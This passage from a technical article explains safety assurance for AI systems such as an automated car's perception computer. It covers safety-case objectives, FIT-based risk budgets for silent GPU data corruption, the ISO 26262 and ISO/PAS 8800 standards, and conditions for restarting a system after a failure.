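A weaker pass criterion is reasonable for very unlikely pairs of faults. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) cites the civil aviation rule that no single fault may lead to a catastrophic failure. Applied to a car, this rule means that the weaker criterion cannot be used for single faults.

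Passing every test doesn't prove that the criteria were right. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, accidents involving modern aircraft have come from wrong or incomplete safety requirements, and none from a failure to verify that a system met its requirements. Their example is the Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight-control software, where the designers hadn't dealt properly with the failure of a single sensor. Someone outside the test team should therefore review the criteria.

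The tests are also a chance to check the records. The Safety Critical Systems Club suggests treating problems found in development and testing as pseudo-incidents and confirming that the system recorded enough to analyse them. An easy check is to give the recording to an engineer who wasn't present and ask what failed, when, and how the car reacted.

### A short safety case

A safety case connects the test results to a claim about the system. For the car in these examples, the claim could be that the car is acceptably safe on city streets at up to 50 km/h when its computing platform fails.

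Hawkins and colleagues divide such a claim into two parts. The designers must show that they identified the hazardous failures correctly and that they dealt with each one sufficiently. They can deal with a failure by changing the design, adding a safety requirement or limiting where and how the system operates. After a design change, they must repeat the failure analysis, because the change may create new failures.

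The Club's assurance objectives are useful for filling in the details. The table uses the numbers from the 2022 edition.

| Objective | Claim for this car | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| COM5-2, hardware misbehaviour | Checks stop at least 90% of harmful wrong outputs caused by the listed faults | Fault injection | Real defects that produce different errors |
| COM4-2, software misbehaviour | Every driver and compiler version gives the reference results | Comparison with a healthy platform | Inputs missing from the comparison |
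| ARC1-3, faults inside the computation | The fallback takes over in time | Power, overload and switching tests | A part that both channels share |
| ARC1-5, incorrect outputs | A radar-based brake stops the car when the object list is wrong | Trials with deliberately omitted obstacles | Obstacles the radar can't detect |
| COM3-4 and ARC2-3, analysis after incidents | Engineers can reconstruct a failure | The test with an absent engineer | An incident that nobody notices |

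The last entry is a problem for autonomous systems. The Safety Critical Systems Club notes that a system may cause an accident without being damaged, so its operator has to search the logs regularly instead of waiting for a report. The table is far from complete. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) contains argument templates for systems with machine-learning components, which a team could use to build a fuller case.

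### Can a system meet the hardware objective literally?

Objective COM5-2 is that hardware misbehaviour "does not result in incorrect outputs from the algorithm". Taken literally, this allows no exceptions, so a designer would need checks that catch every wrong result, including those from defects nobody has seen yet. No finite series of tests can prove that the checks do this. Even the rounding differences between chips, described earlier, could violate the objective.

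A designer could define "the algorithm" to include its checks. If a check then blocks a wrong number, that number never becomes an output, and the objective is met for that fault. But this doesn't help with wrong numbers that the checks miss.

The Club's explanation of this objective is less strict than the headline. The Club expects the argument to cover hardware misbehaviour and include protections against it. Its guidance also places this objective among activities that mainly prevent faults, and has a separate group of objectives for tolerating them. One objective in that separate group, ARC1-5, requires the system to tolerate incorrect outputs.

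In practice, a safety case can claim COM5-2 only for a stated list of faults and with measured coverage. The system has to tolerate the remaining wrong outputs. The University of York's *Understanding and controlling deviations from required behaviour* has an objective that a designer can meet as written, which is that deviations in operation, including those from random failures, will not lead to unacceptable safety risk.

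COM5-2 is useful even though the system already has to tolerate wrong outputs from the model. A platform fault can disable the checks that would have caught a wrong output, whereas a model error usually leaves the rest of the computer working. A platform fault can also corrupt every frame for as long as the car is running. Preventing most of these errors reduces how often the system has to rely entirely on its final safeguard.

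McDermid and colleagues say that general frameworks such as the Club's fall short of objective criteria for compliance, and the criticism is fair here. The Club leaves users to justify what is "appropriate", and in 2022 it did not yet consider its objectives proven through use. The Club's working group on autonomous systems (SASWG) published a newer edition, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4*, in February 2024, so anyone writing a safety case now should take the exact wording from there.

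### A risk budget for silent corruption

A risk budget replaces "acceptably safe" with a number that the designer can add up. For silent corruption, the simplest version is

dangerous failure rate = fault rate × share harmful × share undetected

The ByteDance data gave a rate of 514 FIT per GPU. Suppose that 5% of the corrupted results would be harmful and the checks catch 90% of those in time:

514 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 2.6 FIT

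With 50% coverage, the result is 514 × 0.05 × 0.50 = 12.9 FIT. The 5% and 50% figures are invented, and a designer would have to measure the real values.

ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, sets a target of less than 10 FIT for its highest integrity level, ASIL D. Only the first result meets this target. The result equals 10 FIT when coverage is 61%. If the software checked only one calculation in ten, as a training cluster might do to save time, coverage would be about 10% and the result would be 23 FIT.

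The 10 FIT budget has to cover all random hardware failures that could cause the same hazard, including those in sensors, power supplies and brake electronics. At 2.6 FIT, silent corruption in one GPU already uses about a quarter of it. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly point out that infrastructure failures use up part of an AI service's risk budget, so the AI itself has to meet a stricter requirement.

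In a fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive an hour a day, 2.6 FIT means one dangerous failure about every 11 years, and 12.9 FIT means one about every two years.

#### Detected failures also belong in the budget

The simple formula treats every detected fault as harmless, which is true only if the response works. If the fallback works 99% of the time, the system handles 0.90 × 0.99, or 89.1%, of harmful faults, and the result rises from 2.6 to 2.8 FIT.

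That change is small, but it is large for faults that are common and easy to detect. On the H100 GPUs in the Delta supercomputer, an uncorrectable memory error stopped the program about once every 88,768 hours, or 11,265 FIT. If every such stop were harmful without a fallback, a fallback that worked 99% of the time would reduce the rate of harmful stops to 113 FIT.

To stay within the remaining 7.4 FIT, the fallback would have to work in 99.93% of cases. Proving this would take about 4,600 failure-free takeovers in a row. A carmaker can run that many on an automated test bench but hardly on a track.

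Failure rates from common causes can be even higher. In the earlier two-channel example, shared causes disabled both channels at a rate of 2 × 10^−6 per hour, or 2,000 FIT. That figure was invented, but a designer who has reduced silent corruption to 2.6 FIT should probably look at the shared power supply next.

#### Why a carmaker can't simply use 514 FIT

The 514 FIT rate comes from GPUs in a data centre, and several things would be different in a car.

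A car's computer uses a different chip. It has to start in winter, withstand heat and vibration, and run on an uneven power supply, perhaps for 15 years. But it is also idle most of the day, so the number could be higher or lower for a car.

The work is different too, since ByteDance's GPUs were training language models. The rate also covers only screened GPUs and detected incidents.

A fleet average also hides the cars at risk. If one GPU in 1,000 were defective and caused all the incidents, the rate in the car with that GPU would be 514,000 FIT, or one corrupted result in less than 2,000 hours of driving. If 5% of those results were harmful and coverage was 90%, the car's dangerous failure rate would be 2,570 FIT. The fleet would still meet the target, but passengers in that car would be exposed to 257 times the permitted rate. This is a strong reason to replace a GPU after a few unexplained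 alarms, even if the fleet's figures look good.

Aircraft need a separate entry for radiation. A safety analysis may have to include the effects of single particles, depending partly on how critical the system is and how it contributes to catastrophic or hazardous failures, according to a research report for the FAA, the American aviation regulator.

### What the standards add for AI

The 2026 paper *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes ISO 26262 as fault-oriented. Under the standard, engineers rate each hazardous event by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation occurs and how well people could control it, and this rating determines the integrity level. A failure to brake on a motorway would probably rate much higher than a failed seat heater.

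A second standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without any fault, such as low sun blinding a camera. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts and extends both standards for AI. According to ISO (2024), it covers insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors in a vehicle's AI elements. It also covers interactions with AI elements outside the vehicle, so a model in the cloud can be in scope.

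*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains which standard applies to each part of a system. A conventional program that prepares data for a neural network stays under ISO 26262, even though it is part of the AI system, while the network itself comes under ISO/PAS 8800. In the car example, the small radar controller would stay under ISO 26262, and only the learned perception would need ISO/PAS 8800.

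ISO/PAS 8800 sets out a repeating cycle of development and verification for the AI part. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the sources engineers should use to derive the safety requirements, including the range of possible inputs, the safety analysis of the AI system, and weaknesses found during operation. A failure in service should therefore lead to a new or revised requirement as well as a repair. The abstract of the draft, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, also mentions architectural measures against failures and the evidence that an assurance argument needs.

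ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't supply the numbers for the risk budget. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises it for assuming that somebody has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. According to the paper, this hasn't been done for Level 3 systems, which may hand over driving to a person. The designer of such a car still has to work out how much of the 10 FIT to allocate to the perception computer.

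*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes an argument that fits both ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800. A separate monitor detects when the AI fails silently and triggers the safe state, providing the coverage that the AI can't. This is a reasonable way to write the safety case if the monitor runs on separate hardware and the designer claims only the coverage measured in tests.

Standards for AI in other industries are less advanced. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) describes methods and risk factors. A technical specification in several parts, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to follow. According to *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body DIN's project page for part 1, that part will contain requirements for AI inside safety functions and for conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI. The requirements for conventional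 functions would cover most designs with a simple fallback. The comment period for the draft of part 3, which contains examples, closed on 11 April, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. The specification was still in preparation in spring 2026, so designers should check its status before citing it.

### Conditions for returning to service

After a failure, an operator is under pressure to restart quickly, so it helps to agree on the conditions for restarting beforehand. Hawkins and colleagues limit their guidance to work done before a system enters operation, so operators have to write most of these conditions themselves.

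1. **The faulty device is out of service.** Somebody has to block it by serial number, or the scheduling software may give it new work after a reboot. Passing a standard test isn't enough to let it back in. Replaying the original workload, as SDCHunter does, is stronger evidence.

2. **The model files are correct.** The operator compares fingerprints of the weights, drivers, compiler and configuration with stored ones, using a different machine for the comparison. If anything differs, the operator reloads the software from a protected copy. The Safety Critical Systems Club adds two conditions for reloading during operation: the system must be able to do without the processing in the meantime, and false alarms must be rare.

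3. **Engineers have found the cause or bounded it.** A bounded cause is one where they know which devices, software versions and conditions it can affect. Swapping parts is a good way to find out. If the errors follow a GPU to another server, the GPU is the likely cause. If they stay with the old server, the power supply or cooling is more likely. If they occur on every machine with the new driver, engineers can go back to the previous version.

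4. **The restart happens in stages.** At first the system can run without controlling anything, while engineers compare its outputs with those of a healthy one. Next it gets a small share of the work, and finally all of it.

5. **The records are safe.** Engineers copy the logs and keep the faulty part before anyone reinstalls software or returns the part to the manufacturer.

6. **The people affected know.** A hospital needs to know which scans to read again, and "some results may be inaccurate" doesn't tell it that. A useful message names the times and the server.

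A repair can change how the AI behaves. The Club counts changes to supporting software and hardware, as well as new model weights, as adaptations that need control. It suggests testing them in a fixed collection of situations, each with its own minimum performance. An average could hide a serious loss. If a new GPU improves detection by day but worsens it at night, the overall score may stay the same even though the system fails the night-time test.

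The operator can use the fault's earlier frequency to calculate how long each stage should last. If the fault affected one request in 1,000, about 3,000 requests without an error are good evidence that the rate has fallen. If it stopped a car once every 200 hours, the operator needs about 600 hours without a stop, which 20 cars can drive in four days at eight hours a day. These hours count only if they include the conditions in which the fault occurred, such as hot weather for a computer that failed in the heat.

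Staging also protects against a bad repair. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the CrowdStrike crash as a reminder that the way a company distributes updates is itself a risk. An operator who sends a hurried repair to every machine at once could cause a second outage if the repair is faulty.

### Restarting when the cause remains unknown

Sometimes engineers can't find the cause of a failure because the logs are incomplete, the part passes every test, and the failure doesn't return. Waiting for an explanation could then keep a useful system out of service indefinitely. But the system working again is no reason to restart it, because a system with an intermittent fault also works between failures.

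A restart can be justified if the system would stay safe even with the same failure recurring at the same rate. For example, suppose a fleet has had one unexplained shutdown of a car's main computer in 500,000 hours of driving. The best estimate of the shutdown rate is 2,000 FIT, but a single event is compatible with a rate of up to about 9,500 FIT at 95% confidence. If the fallback worked as planned, and tests support a success rate of 99.9%, the rate of shutdowns in which the fallback also fails is at most about 9.5 FIT, which uses almost the entire budget. The operator could reasonably restart at lower speeds, where a failed takeover does less harm, and add equipment to record the next shutdown.

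The calculation assumes the cars fail independently. If an unknown cause stopped 100 cars together, the operator has to assume it could happen again and ask whether the city could cope. Limiting the number of cars in one area would then help more than further testing of individual cars. Baidu's service in Wuhan resumed without a published cause, so outsiders can't tell whether the company had contained the problem or merely waited.

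Returning a system to service is harder to justify after a silent failure than after a crash. If a hospital's classifier gave wrong results and only a clinician noticed, the system's checks missed the fault and could miss it again. Until engineers have a check that would have caught the original error, the hospital should have clinicians read every scan.

The calculation also fails if the cause might have been an attack, since an attacker can repeat it at will. In that case the operator should first reload all software from a protected copy, replace passwords and keys, and restrict who can run programs on the machine.

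Whoever approves a restart before the cause of the failure is known should sign the approval and give it an expiry date. If the investigation hasn't found the cause by then, someone has to decide again, using any data the added recorders have captured.
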